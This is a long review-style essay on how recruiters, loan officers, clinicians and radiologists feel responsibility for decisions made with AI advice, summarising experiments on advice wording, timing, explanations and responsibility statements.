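One senior recruiter used an AI agent to screen résumés and could "almost blindly" move the 15% it approved to the next interview. She said she still felt in control because "I am still the responsible one" and the bot did only what she told it to do. She based her sense of responsibility on having given the instructions rather than on having checked the results. Few working professionals in these fields have described feeling responsible so directly. But she was talking about the tool in general and about candidates it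 had approved, so we don't know whether she felt responsible for anyone it had turned down.

Other recruiters' accounts of their work fit less well with their sense of control. A recruitment director said his team did not use AI for "real decisions in hiring", but the team used Google's Gemini to turn conversations with hiring managers into interview questions and scoring rubrics, with little editing. His staff once did not notice that an item on an AI-written rubric did not belong there, and they ranked candidates inappropriately as a result. Each interviewer could have scored the answers carefully and felt that the scores were her own, even though the criteria had come from the software.

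Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" and argue that recruiters underestimate its influence. That is plausible, but the interviews could not measure that influence, because nobody compared the same recruiters' decisions with and without AI. A recruiter may also read an AI-written rubric, agree with it and reasonably regard it as hers. The sample was small and probably unusual, since the researchers messaged 560 people on LinkedIn to find 19 of the participants.

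Recruiters felt less free to decide whether to use AI at all. "The company is asking us to use it," one said, and another's employer had set a corporate goal for the next year of using AI to be more productive. These employers required or encouraged staff to use the tools but did not tell them to accept every result, which may help explain why recruiters who felt pushed to use AI still regarded the final choice as theirs.

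Recruiters were most confident that judging whether someone would fit in was their job. Applicants now use AI to match their résumés to job descriptions, so recruiters distrust résumés that look perfect and rely on "gut instinct" instead. One recruiter said she knew the small culture of each team and "AI doesn't know that". Another admitted that such judgements left "so much room for bias". Recruiters may therefore feel the most ownership of the choices that are hardest to justify to a rejected applicant.

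### Trusting advice and following it

Two experiments with recruitment professionals tested how they respond to advice. Neither measured ownership.

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, asked 694 French professionals to compare two invented résumés for a job as an HR manager. One matched the job description and the other was clearly weaker. Some participants received no advice, while others received a recommendation for one candidate, from either the head of a recruitment agency or an algorithm.

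Participants trusted the human's advice more than the algorithm's, by about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale. Yet when the advice favoured the weaker candidate, 55% ranked that candidate first if the advice came from the algorithm, compared with 40% if it came from the human. Without advice, 36% ranked the weaker candidate first. Correct advice from either source hardly changed how participants scored the two résumés.

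Bad advice from the algorithm therefore misled more recruiters than bad advice from the human, even though the recruiters who received the algorithm's advice trusted it less. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux also report that the recruiters most likely to follow the algorithm's bad advice were those who thought their own judgement was better than the algorithm's. Such a recruiter might well say that the choice was entirely hers, much as some of the American doctors in Ryan and colleagues' experiment did not report how much AI had influenced them. But confidence in one's judgement differs from feeling responsible for a choice, and participants may have assumed that the algorithm's advice reflected something they had missed.

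More experienced recruiters were, if anything, more likely to follow the bad advice. By contrast, in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance. Most of the improvement came from experienced recruiters. The French professionals made only one choice, so they had no chance to learn.

In *Recruiters prefer expert recommendations over digital hiring algorithm*, Oberst, De Quintana and colleagues (2020) asked 135 recruitment professionals to make 20 choices between candidates for a pharmacologist job. Each candidate had an algorithm's score and a co-worker's recommendation, and participants would accept a candidate with a lower score if the co-worker's recommendation was as strong as possible.

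The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the French one. Participants in Oberst and colleagues' study had to weigh a colleague against an algorithm, while each French participant heard from only one adviser. A recruiter may prefer a colleague's opinion when she has both and still follow a score when that is all she has. She may also value a colleague who can share the blame for a bad hire, but Oberst and colleagues measured only participants' preferences.

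Direct ratings of responsibility in hiring come from imagined cases. For example, Langer and colleagues gave such cases to mostly student participants, and managers in Poznań considered cases about sensitive personal data.

### Credit for a good hire

A recruiter who lets a score decide may get less blame for a bad hire and less credit for a good one. Nolan, Carter and Dalal (2016) examined this in *Threat of Technological Unemployment* with standardised hiring methods, such as structured interviews, in which interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and use a formal rating scale.

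In the first of two studies, people thought a manager had caused and controlled a hiring outcome less if the manager had used a standardised method. In the second, hiring managers expected to lose credit in the same way. According to NeoAcademic's *hiring managers fear being replaced by io technology* (2016), the choice of method explained 22% of the variation in how much control managers expected others to think they had. Managers who expected less credit were more worried that the method would make them look less valuable to their employer, and so were less willing to use it.

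The explanation is the *discounting principle*, by which people give less weight to one cause of a result when they can see another that would also explain it. If a structured interview could have identified the best candidate by itself, the manager's skill seems to matter less. *Threat of Technological Unemployment, Use Intentions, and the Promotion of Structured Interviews* (Nolan, Dalal and Carter, 2020) cites research in medicine and accounting in which using standardised decision aids reduced both the credit and the blame professionals received.

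A structured interview still needs someone to conduct it, so a score that ranks candidates automatically could reduce a manager's credit even more, but the studies did not test that. They measured what other people thought and what managers expected others to think, not whether managers felt that the hire was their own work.

Some recruiters seem to feel threatened by tools that do part of their job. One who used ChatGPT to write screening questions told Surati and colleagues that she was "just reading from a prompter" and that "you might as well put me out of a job". In Li and colleagues' study, an HR vice-president said her recruiters strongly resisted a chatbot that asked candidates the same questions they did. She thought they felt threatened, but the researchers did not hear from those recruiters.

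Wanting credit could also lead people to override good advice. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that introduced job tests for low-skilled service work. Managers who appeared to hire against the tests' recommendations ended up with worse employees on average. The researchers take this as a sign that these managers were often biased or mistaken. Some may have wanted to show that their judgement mattered, but this cannot be determined from hiring records. Chen and colleagues raise the possibility that loan officers, too, might override AI to prove their worth and keep their jobs.

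### Loan officers who overrule the model

A small change to the software can make lenders depart more from a model's recommendations. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a field experiment with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. All used a credit-scoring service that recommended how much credit to give each customer. Half received a slider, set to the recommended amount, and an instruction to adjust it to reflect their "expertise and private information".

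After the change, departures from the recommendations rose 18% more at companies with the slider than at the others. Their customers' credit risk improved overall, but the gain came only from private businesses with no public accounts or social media presence. When several lenders competed for a customer, companies with the slider took on worse risks but won more future sales.

The slider made adjusting the recommendation an expected part of the job, unlike the override process for Allegheny County's supervisors. A lender who moved it might feel responsible for the final amount, but Costello and colleagues recorded only lending and its results. The participants were also suppliers giving trade credit, not bank loan officers.

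At the lender Chen and colleagues studied, officers made the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation and meeting the applicant online for about half an hour. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved. The table compares the average terms the AI recommended for the approved loans with those the officers chose.

| | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
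| Amount (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Length (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Profit per loan (yuan) | 13,377 (estimated) | 13,153 |

The officers' decisions were slightly less profitable on average than the AI's terms, but did better on 52% of the loans. The AI's profit is a rough estimate because Chen and colleagues counted loans the AI would have refused as if the lender had made them on the AI's terms.

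These officers had an unusual reason to override the AI. The company had let it decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023, but a cap on interest rates led to so many rejections that the business could not grow. The company then hired officers to make the final decisions. Norm theory suggests that overriding feels worse when it is unusual. Because these officers overrode the AI constantly and had jobs largely for that reason, approving a loan against its advice may not have felt risky to them.

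The loan officers' targets pushed them towards approval. The number of loans they approved affected their bonuses, and a large screen in their meeting room showed everyone's progress. Officers who had fallen behind their colleagues made less profitable changes to the AI's terms, and so did those working in the last hour on a Friday. In a randomised experiment on car loans, *Rise of the Machines* found that algorithmic decisions earned 10.2% more profit than human ones and had 6.8% lower default rates. The gap was wider at cut-offs where the underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

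From July 2024, the Chinese lender gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on the officer's loans over the previous 12 months. After this change, information that officers had gathered themselves, such as whether a borrower's son would help with the payments, improved their decisions more than before. Being from the same town as the borrower no longer clearly harmed decisions. Fatigue began to make decisions worse, perhaps because officers were thinking harder about each loan.

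Officers may have felt more responsible for defaults once their pay depended on them, or they may just have been protecting their bonuses. There was also no comparison group, so something else that changed that summer could have contributed. The rule did not count good borrowers whom officers refused. An officer who wrongly refused a borrower missed at most one approval towards her total, and she would probably never find out about the mistake.

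In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which loan officers who saw the reasons for an algorithm's recommendations overrode it more selectively and rejected fewer qualified borrowers, without approving significantly more risky loans. Lu says accountability rests with "the entire decision-making system". This is an opinion about who should be accountable, and it gives a wrongly refused borrower no particular person to complain to.

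None of these lending studies asked officers how responsible they felt for a default or a wrongful refusal, or who they thought should answer for one.

### People who imagined working in a bank

Nyilasy and colleagues' paper opens with a loan officer whose team has been rejecting qualified applicants from a legally protected group. She insists that she followed the workflow, while the software's supplier argues that the model only made recommendations. But the 1,801 participants in the paper's four studies came from an online survey panel and were not recruited as loan officers.

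The extra responsibility people accepted with an AI partner also appeared in two more studies, in which some participants imagined being on the team and others judged an employee. In the table, a score of 50 means responsibility was split equally between the partners.

| Mistake | Person judged | With an AI partner | With a human partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discriminatory lending | Self | 55.6 | 45.3 |
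| Discriminatory lending | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Falsified financial information | Another employee | 64.6 or 65.6 | 51.4 |
| Wrong file numbers | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |

The paper's two figures for falsified information with an AI partner differ too little to matter. People assigned themselves eight to ten points less responsibility than they assigned another employee in the same position. A study that asked only observers would therefore overstate how responsible people say they are, even if it correctly showed that responsibility ratings rise with an AI partner.

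People may have felt different amounts of responsibility for falsified information and wrong file numbers, even though the scores were similar. The slider only recorded how they divided responsibility, so someone who would feel terrible about the falsified information and barely care about the file numbers could still put 65% on the human each time.

The results also give limited support to the idea that AI threatens people's sense of their own worth. In the study about loans that customers couldn't afford, participants with an AI partner did not feel significantly more threatened than those with a human colleague. The more threatened participants felt, the less responsibility they took, but the effect was slight, at about two points for each step on the seven-point threat scale. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that this threat does not explain why people take more responsibility with an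 AI partner. However, participants only imagined a bank job for a few minutes, so they had much less to fear from being replaced than a loan officer who depends on the job.

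## How the form, timing and explanation of advice change ownership

In the trade-credit experiment, a slider led suppliers to depart more from a model's recommendations, although the model stayed the same. Designers also decide whether software gives a probability or recommends an action, whether its output appears before or after the professional has formed a view, and whether it gives reasons. These choices affect how closely people follow advice, but there is much less evidence that they affect how responsible people feel. When Langer and colleagues measured felt responsibility directly, the timing of the advice made no clear difference.

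### Naming a risk or naming an action

Albright argued that one prediction is compatible with many recommendations. A professional who sees only the prediction therefore has more of the decision left to make than one who also sees a recommendation, so we might expect her to feel more ownership of it.

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested the effect of wording on 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. Some saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", while others saw only a flag, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". The researchers also biased one version of the model to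 favour the police when the man was African-American or Muslim.

The table shows how many times higher the odds of calling the police were when the model recommended doing so or flagged the call. A value of 1 means the advice had no effect.

| Participants | Model | Recommendation | Flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians | Unbiased | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians | Biased | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Others | Unbiased | 2.87 | 1.18 |
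| Others | Biased | 3.82 | 0.99 |

If 30% of clinicians would otherwise have called the police in a particular case, an odds ratio of 2.82 would raise that to about 55%. Participants given no advice showed no clear racial or religious bias. With the biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for white men. The ratio was similar for Muslim men compared with men whose religion the summary did not mention. With the biased flags, neither gap was statistically significant.

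The instructions told participants to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent, so a flag for violence already implied calling the police. Yet participants followed the flag much less than an explicit recommendation, perhaps because they felt the final decision was still theirs. The difference may also be that explicit recommendations appeared on every call, which could have made the model seem more important, while the flag appeared only on some calls and its absence implied sending medical help. The flag also reduced the influence of the unbiased model, which is a drawback of milder wording when the advice is good.

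Adam and colleagues recorded only choices. A clinician who sent the police on the model's recommendation may have felt just as responsible as one who sent them after seeing a flag.

A label can affect professionals' judgements even when they can already see the probability. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI gave its confidence that each finding was present, and a red triangle appeared once that confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start judged findings present 48% of the time when its confidence was between 60% and 65%, compared with 20% when it was between 55% and 59%. Such a small difference in confidence can hardly justify more than doubling the rate of positive judgements. The triangle was still a prediction, since it didn't recommend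 a treatment, but it was closer to a yes-or-no answer than the probability alone.

### One answer or several

A list of options also leaves the professional something to decide. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) reports further results from what appears to be the same drone experiment as *Don't blame me*. Volunteers with only one action, who felt less responsible, also felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than those with a choice of actions. Both of these effects grew over the ten emergencies.

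Among volunteers with several options, those who felt more autonomous also chose correctly more often. Feeling autonomous may have encouraged them to think harder, but choosing correctly could equally have made them feel more autonomous.

Unlike the drone system, a ranked list leaves the lower-ranked options available. Langer and colleagues gave participants a ranking that sorted six job applicants into pairs of high, medium and low suitability. Even someone who trusted it completely had to choose between the top two. That may be one reason participants felt so responsible for their choices. The researchers did not compare the ranking with software that named a single applicant, so this explanation is untested.

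People who have no choice in a decision may try to regain some influence over it. Faas and colleagues cite a case study of loan officers whose main task was to enter information into an AI system and tell applicants its decision. The officers began to manipulate the information to influence the result, much as some pretrial officers adjust the inputs to a risk score. If an institution takes the final decision away from a professional, she may make her own decision earlier, while entering the information, where nobody can see it.

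### Before or after the professional's own judgement

Professionals who see advice before making their own judgment may take it as a starting point and look mainly for reasons to agree. Langer and colleagues also cite a concern that such users feel reduced to a "recipient of the machine's solution". Those who make their own judgment first can use the advice as a check, which should help them feel that the decision is theirs, but they may also be reluctant to reopen a question they have just settled.

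The hiring experiment is the best test of this because it measured felt responsibility. In it, 36 participants saw the software's ranking first, 44 saw it after making a provisional choice, and 42 never saw one. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Ranking first | Ranking after a choice | No ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Felt responsibility, last round | 5.77 | 5.89 | 5.67 |
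| Satisfaction with the decision, last round | 5.74 | 5.93 | 5.65 |
| Confidence in doing this task, first round to last | 5.23 to 5.50 | 5.30 to 5.74 | 5.21 to 5.21 |
| Confidence in hiring generally, before and after the experiment | 4.44 to 4.78 | 4.61 to 5.30 | 4.62 to 5.07 |

Across the rounds, participants who saw the ranking after making a choice were more satisfied with their decisions than the others, by a little under half a standard deviation. Their confidence in their own ability (*self-efficacy*) also rose faster. Felt responsibility differed much less, by 0.13 of a standard deviation between those who saw the ranking first and everyone else. The margin of error runs from a small effect in the opposite direction to a moderate one in the direction the researchers expected. Timing may affect responsibility, but this experiment did not detect an effect.

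Satisfaction and self-efficacy are poor substitutes for a measure of responsibility. Participants who felt more responsible tended to report higher satisfaction (correlation of 0.47) and self-efficacy (0.63), but giving advice later raised both without clearly changing how responsible participants felt. A researcher who measured only satisfaction might have concluded that later advice increases people's ownership of their decisions.

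The gains may come more from agreement than from timing. The ranking matched participants' first choices 84% of the time, and Langer and colleagues suggest that participants took this as feedback that they were doing well. Software that often contradicted them might have left them confused or less confident. A radiologist who sees the AI's answer after giving her own could have either experience, depending on how often the two answers match.

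### Radiologists who read first

Fogliato and colleagues studied the timing of AI advice among 19 radiologists employed by the pet healthcare company Mars. Eleven saw the AI's output together with each X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's output.

Radiologists who saw the AI's output first agreed with it slightly more often than those who read the X-ray first (on 91% of findings compared with 89%). Both figures are high partly because most findings were absent from most X-rays. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag first reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who read the X-ray first. The gap shrank to two points for findings that needed immediate care (67% and 65%), perhaps because radiologists examined those more carefully regardless of the AI's output.

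Reading the image before seeing the AI's output made radiologists less likely to agree with its advice, whether good or bad. The researchers separately analyzed findings on which they expected experts to agree. When the AI was right about these findings, radiologists who saw its output first were correct 96% of the time, compared with 94% for those who read the image first. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its output first were correct 62% of the time, compared with 66% for those who read the image first.

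The radiologists who read first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional judgements. Even where they had disagreed with the AI's flags, they revised only about 5% of their answers. This looks like strong ownership of the first reading, but it could also be reluctance to redo the work. The AI was more accurate overall than either group, so some of the advice they ignored would have helped.

Doctors sometimes change their first answer after seeing an AI's advice. Festor and colleagues found that physicians in the simulated intensive care ward, who also chose before seeing the advice, changed the dose of fluid or of the blood-pressure drug in 46% of trials. A doctor can move a dose slightly towards the recommendation and still regard it as her own, while a radiologist has to reverse her answer about whether a finding is present. The physicians also had one patient's treatment to reconsider,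 rather than 33 findings on a single image.

Requests for a second opinion may also reflect ownership. When radiologists reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen its output first wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had read the images first. Radiologists who had already committed to an answer may have been more willing to rely on it without a colleague's support, or they may have paid less attention to the AI. Some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, so a few individuals could have produced much of the difference.

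Radiologists who read first also seemed to value the AI less. They called it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% among the others, although with so few radiologists that difference could be due to chance. Both groups spent an average of about three minutes on each image. The hiring participants were most satisfied with their decisions when the software came second. These results are compatible because a person can be pleased with her own decision and still see little use in software advice that comes afterwards.

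People who record a first answer may also feel worse about having followed bad advice, whether or not they feel more responsible. Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which people who reversed decisions felt more regret, even though reversing led to better results.

Another option is to let people ask for advice when they want it. Faas and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants who could choose whether to reveal AI support felt more autonomous than those who always had it, but performed worse. They suspect this was because participants who could choose made less use of mostly accurate advice. Giving professionals control over when advice appears may make them feel more autonomous without helping the people affected by their decisions.

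Giving radiologists and AI separate tasks would avoid some of these problems. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* describes one of the arrangements that Rajpurkar and Topol propose, in which the radiologist leads the diagnosis and AI helps with secondary tasks such as drafting the report. The AI would then have fewer chances to contradict her diagnosis. But if it drafted the report, she might feel that the diagnosis was hers and the report only partly so.

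### Whether reasons help a professional adopt advice

One view is that explanations let professionals take ownership of advice. *Critical Engagement* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that medical practitioners who understand how a model reached its recommendation can engage with it critically, then keep or change their own judgement. If they agree with the reasons, they can defend the decision to a patient on those grounds.

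The opposite prediction is that explanations make it easier to defer to the advice. A doctor could repeat a plausible explanation as her justification without checking whether it fits her patient. Adam and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that explanations sometimes make people worse at detecting an AI's mistakes.

Both views predict that people will follow explained advice more often, so a rise in agreement cannot show which is right. A better test would pair wrong advice with a visibly flawed explanation. A doctor who had thought through the reasons should reject the advice, while one who only wanted reassurance might accept it. Researchers would also have to ask the doctors whose decision it felt like.

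*Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Ackerhans et al., 2025) measured reactions to explanations but not how responsible participants felt. The 292 participants in Germany were 278 medical students, eight physicians and six nurses. Each read about fictional software that rated a hospital patient as being at high risk of sepsis. The researchers randomly varied whether the software explained which patient data had produced the score and whether it required the user's signature. They also randomly varied whether it recommended specific steps, such as changing a catheter, or made a general call for prevention.

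Participants rated their trust in the software and how much it threatened their professional identity, including whether it reduced their control over clinical decisions. The table shows the estimated effects in points on five-point scales.

| Feature | Trust in the software | Threat to professional identity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation of the score | +0.51 | +0.35 among people with equal trust, but no clear overall effect |
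| Detailed treatment advice | +0.26 | No clear effect (−0.07) |
| Required signature | No clear effect (+0.02) | +0.34 |

Explanations had two opposing effects on how threatened people felt by the software. They increased trust, and people who trusted the software more felt less threatened. But among people with the same level of trust, those who saw an explanation felt more threatened. The researchers suggest that seeing what the software can do may make doctors' expertise seem less special. Overall, an explanation changed the threat score by only 0.07 points, which could easily be chance.

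The main analysis allowed the effect of an explanation to depend on the other two features, so the 0.35 probably describes software with neither detailed advice nor a signature. In a simpler analysis, the figure for an explanation was 0.14 and not statistically significant. The 0.34 for a signature likewise probably applies to software that gives no explanation. Across all versions, a signature went with only about 0.17 points more threat, judging by the correlation that Ackerhans and colleagues report. The average threat score was also low, at 1.91 out of 5.

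Detailed treatment advice increased trust without making these participants feel clearly more threatened, though it might have seemed the feature most likely to threaten doctors because it tells them what to do. Students may welcome instructions that an experienced doctor would find intrusive. The advice also linked to national guidelines, which participants may have seen as the real authority.

How threatened someone feels is a poor guide to how much ownership she feels. Signing a decision could make her feel both more responsible and more threatened, because she has to answer for software she does not control. A doctor might also feel no threat because she regards the software's decisions as not her responsibility.

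### Radiologists whose software gave no reasons

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied what professionals do with unexplained advice in real work. Over ten months they spent more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The radiologists used AI to look for lung or breast cancer or to estimate a child's bone age. They formed their own view before seeing the AI's result, which came without reasons and differed from their view in most of the cases observed.

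Radiologists looking for lung cancer investigated their disagreements with the AI. They enlarged the area it had marked, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. One had to consider three possible nodules that he had not noted himself. He accepted two and rejected the third. These radiologists could adopt the AI's result as their own without knowing how it was produced, because they found their own reasons for it in the scan.

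One radiologist in that department said she would keep examining scans closely because "at the end of the day, you're still responsible". The research on design includes few remarks about responsibility, and this one is about radiologists in general. She may have meant that she felt responsible or that others would hold her responsible.

The breast radiologists mostly dismissed the AI's marks after a quick look. Each evaluated over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes per case on average. The radiologists who assessed children's bone age had more trouble making sense of the result. They compared each X-ray with textbook images at one-year intervals, but the software gave ages such as 11 years and 8 months. One said that if someone asked how she knew that, she would have to answer, "I don't really know." Part of the difficulty was the form of the advice, which was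 more precise than she could defend.

Lebovitz and colleagues use "unengaged" both for radiologists who ignore the AI and for those who accept its result without much thought. But a radiologist who ignores the AI makes the decision herself, while one who accepts its result without checking may have little reason to think of the decision as hers.

The fieldwork cannot show whether explanations would have helped, because none of the tools gave any. The departments also differed in workload, the kind of images they used and how uncertain the task was before the AI produced a result. The researchers conclude that explanations may enable professionals to use AI's advice but cannot guarantee it, since studying an explanation takes time. The technology behind the bone-age software could have shown which parts of the X-ray mattered most, but the hospital had not implemented that feature. A leader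 of AI research there thought explanations were unnecessary if the tool performed well.

### The same chest scan under two designs

Suppose a 58-year-old man with a cough has a chest X-ray that shows a faint shadow. Under the first design, the radiologist sees "CT scan recommended", with no reasons, as soon as she opens the image. Under the second, she records her own reading before the software gives a 30% probability of cancer, outlines the shadow and lists the features that raised its estimate. The table compares what we might expect from the second design with the evidence.

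| Expected under the second design | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| She follows the software less closely | Adam and colleagues support this for wording, and Fogliato and colleagues for timing |
| She is more satisfied with her decision | Langer and colleagues support this for timing, among mostly students with a reliable ranking |
| She trusts the software more | Ackerhans and colleagues support this for explanations, among mostly medical students |
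| She finds the decision easier to defend | Radiologists' comments in Lebovitz and colleagues make this plausible, but there was no comparison |
| She feels more responsible | Langer and colleagues found no clear effect of timing, and the studies of wording and explanations did not measure it |

The effects of the three features may also offset each other. Showing a radiologist the software's probability after her own reading should make her less likely to follow it, while a convincing explanation might make her more likely to. A hospital that replaced the first design with the second might therefore see no change in how often radiologists order CT scans, even if each feature had an effect.

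Suppose she decides against a CT scan under both designs, and the shadow turns out to be cancer. She may expect a deviation penalty only under the first design, where she overrode a recommendation. Under the second, the software pointed to the same shadow but never recommended an action. But the mistake could feel more completely her own under the second design, because she considered the probability and the reasons and still chose not to order the scan.

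## What happens when professionals are told they are responsible

An institution can also leave the software as it is and tell staff that the decision is theirs. This assumes that being told makes professionals feel responsible, that feeling responsible makes them check the advice, and that checking improves their decisions. Researchers have tested each assumption, mostly on students, and the statement alone has had little effect. In a 2026 trial, physicians told that they were fully responsible diagnosed no more accurately than physicians told nothing.

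### Ninety-six physicians and GPT-5.2

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) compared three ways of assigning responsibility. The study enrolled 105 licensed hospital physicians in China online and excluded nine who failed attention checks, which left 24 in each of four groups.

Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam, five easy and five difficult. She gave a first diagnosis and rated her confidence in it from 1 to 7. GPT-5.2, a model made by OpenAI, then gave its own diagnosis with reasons. If the two diagnoses matched, she went on to the next case; otherwise, she could keep or revise hers.

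Three of the groups began by reading a statement about how responsibility was divided between the physician and the AI's developers. One group was told that the physician was fully responsible, and another that responsibility was split equally. Both groups saw a matching reminder before they finalised a diagnosis. In the third group, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic responsibility", reminders of accountability appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group saw no statement or reminders.

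| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No statement (control) | 59.2% | | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to +9.8) | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to +0.7) | 0.383 |
| Reminders at disagreement | 71.7% | +12.5 (+4.3 to +20.7) | 0.040 |

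Reminders at disagreement led to about one more correct diagnosis in every ten cases than in the control group. Telling physicians that they shared responsibility equally seemed to lead to about one fewer, although that difference could be due to chance. Telling them that they were fully responsible made almost no difference, perhaps because they already assumed they were responsible, as did most of the doctors interviewed in Germany and Belgium.

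The last column shows *calibration*, or how well confidence matched accuracy. Liu and Wu converted the confidence ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, counted a correct diagnosis as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and took the absolute difference, so lower scores are better. Suppose a physician's average rating is 5.5, which converts to 0.75. If she diagnoses six out of ten cases correctly, the gap is 0.15, the same as the control group's average. The gap of 0.383 under equal responsibility probably reflects overconfidence. If every physician in that group was overconfident, they were about 88% confident on average and right half the time.

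This example compares averages over the ten cases. Liu and Wu probably did the same, since a case-by-case comparison could hardly produce a figure as low as 0.040. But averages can make a physician look better at judging her own answers than she is. If she is 70% confident about every case and gets seven right, her gap is zero, even though she has no idea which three she got wrong. With only ten cases, even a well-calibrated physician would usually have a gap of about 0.1 by chance, so 0.040 is surprisingly low and needs confirming with more cases.

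The reason the reminders helped is also unclear. Physicians in the equal-responsibility and reminder groups agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the other physicians, but the equal-responsibility group was the least accurate and the reminder group the most accurate. The reminders may have helped physicians tell good advice from bad, but readers cannot check this because the article's text does not include GPT-5.2's accuracy. The pause may also have helped. A fifth group shown only "please check this case again" would show whether the reminder has to mention responsibility.

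Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility equally may have made physicians less vigilant, but acknowledge that they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. Their closest measure was credit, and physicians in the reminder and equal-responsibility groups were less inclined to credit the diagnoses entirely to themselves. Decision ownership includes credit, so the most accurate physicians may have felt less ownership than those who were told they were fully responsible. That does not fit the idea that reminders work by making a decision feel more like one's own.

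The groups were small. The physicians knew which arrangement they were in, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Their decisions also affected no real patients and carried no risk of a lawsuit. Liu and Wu publicly recorded their planned outcomes and analyses before collecting data, but registered the study as a clinical trial only afterwards. The journal's editor judged the risk of bias to be low but advised readers to assess claims about the main outcomes carefully.

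### A hiring task with a notice about the law

Liu and Wu could not tell whether a statement changes what people feel or how much they check. *Check the box!* has some evidence on both. In this 2023 experiment, 93 people, 90% of them full-time students, played HR professionals. For each of two jobs, they picked five of ten applicants using a dashboard that scored each applicant's suitability. The researchers made the dashboard overrate two applicants for each job and underrate another. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

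All participants read basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should therefore check all the relevant information. Another group read about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. This group also read that they were "obligated to verify the dashboard's assessment" and responsible for the decision, and that they would later answer questions about their reasoning.

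| Instructions | People | Said they checked because they felt responsible (1–5) | Detailed profile pages opened, first job | Correct choices out of 5, first and second job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 28 | 2.64 | 8.3 | 4.10 and 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 33 | 2.70 | 15.2 | 4.39 and 4.39 |
| Notice of responsibility | 32 | 3.50 | 10.5 | 4.16 and 4.19 |

Participants who read about their responsibility agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible. But according to the software's records, they did not check significantly more than the group with basic instructions. Those warned about errors checked more on some measures, including the number of detailed pages they opened for the first job. Neither instruction significantly improved participants' choices, perhaps because the task was easy. Every group averaged more than four correct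 choices out of five.

The measure of felt responsibility is also flawed. Participants rated how much they agreed that they had checked the dashboard because they "felt responsible for the selection decision due to the GDPR". Someone whose instructions never mentioned the GDPR might well disagree, even if she felt responsible. The higher rating may therefore show only that people remembered the notice. Because the groups were small, the experiment could also have missed a modest increase in checking caused by the notice.

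Both instructions told people to check, but only the warning gave them a reason to expect errors. That may be why the warning worked better. A recruiter who believes a system is reliable can accept that the law makes her responsible and still see checking as a formality.

The experiment gives more support to the last link in the chain, that checking leads to better decisions. People who opened more profiles tended to choose better applicants, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.49 depending on the measure and the job. This does not prove that checking caused the better choices, since more conscientious participants might have done both, but opening profiles was the only way to find the dashboard's errors.

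Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, looked more closely at how people searched. The article describes the same number of participants, with the same average age, doing the same tasks, so it seems to be a further analysis of the 2023 experiment rather than independent confirmation. Participants opened no profiles in 31 of the 186 selections, and all 31 contained errors. In the other selections, people who gave the applicants more equal attention made better choices. Priming people with their responsibility did not make this relationship stronger or weaker.

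### Where accountability reduced errors

Older experiments with simulated flying were more encouraging. Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error in *Automation*, a report for NASA. In an *omission error*, someone misses a problem because the automated aid failed to report it. In a *commission error*, someone follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

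In one study, 80 undergraduates kept a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of them, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.9 of these, although they knew that the aid was fallible and that their other instruments were always right.

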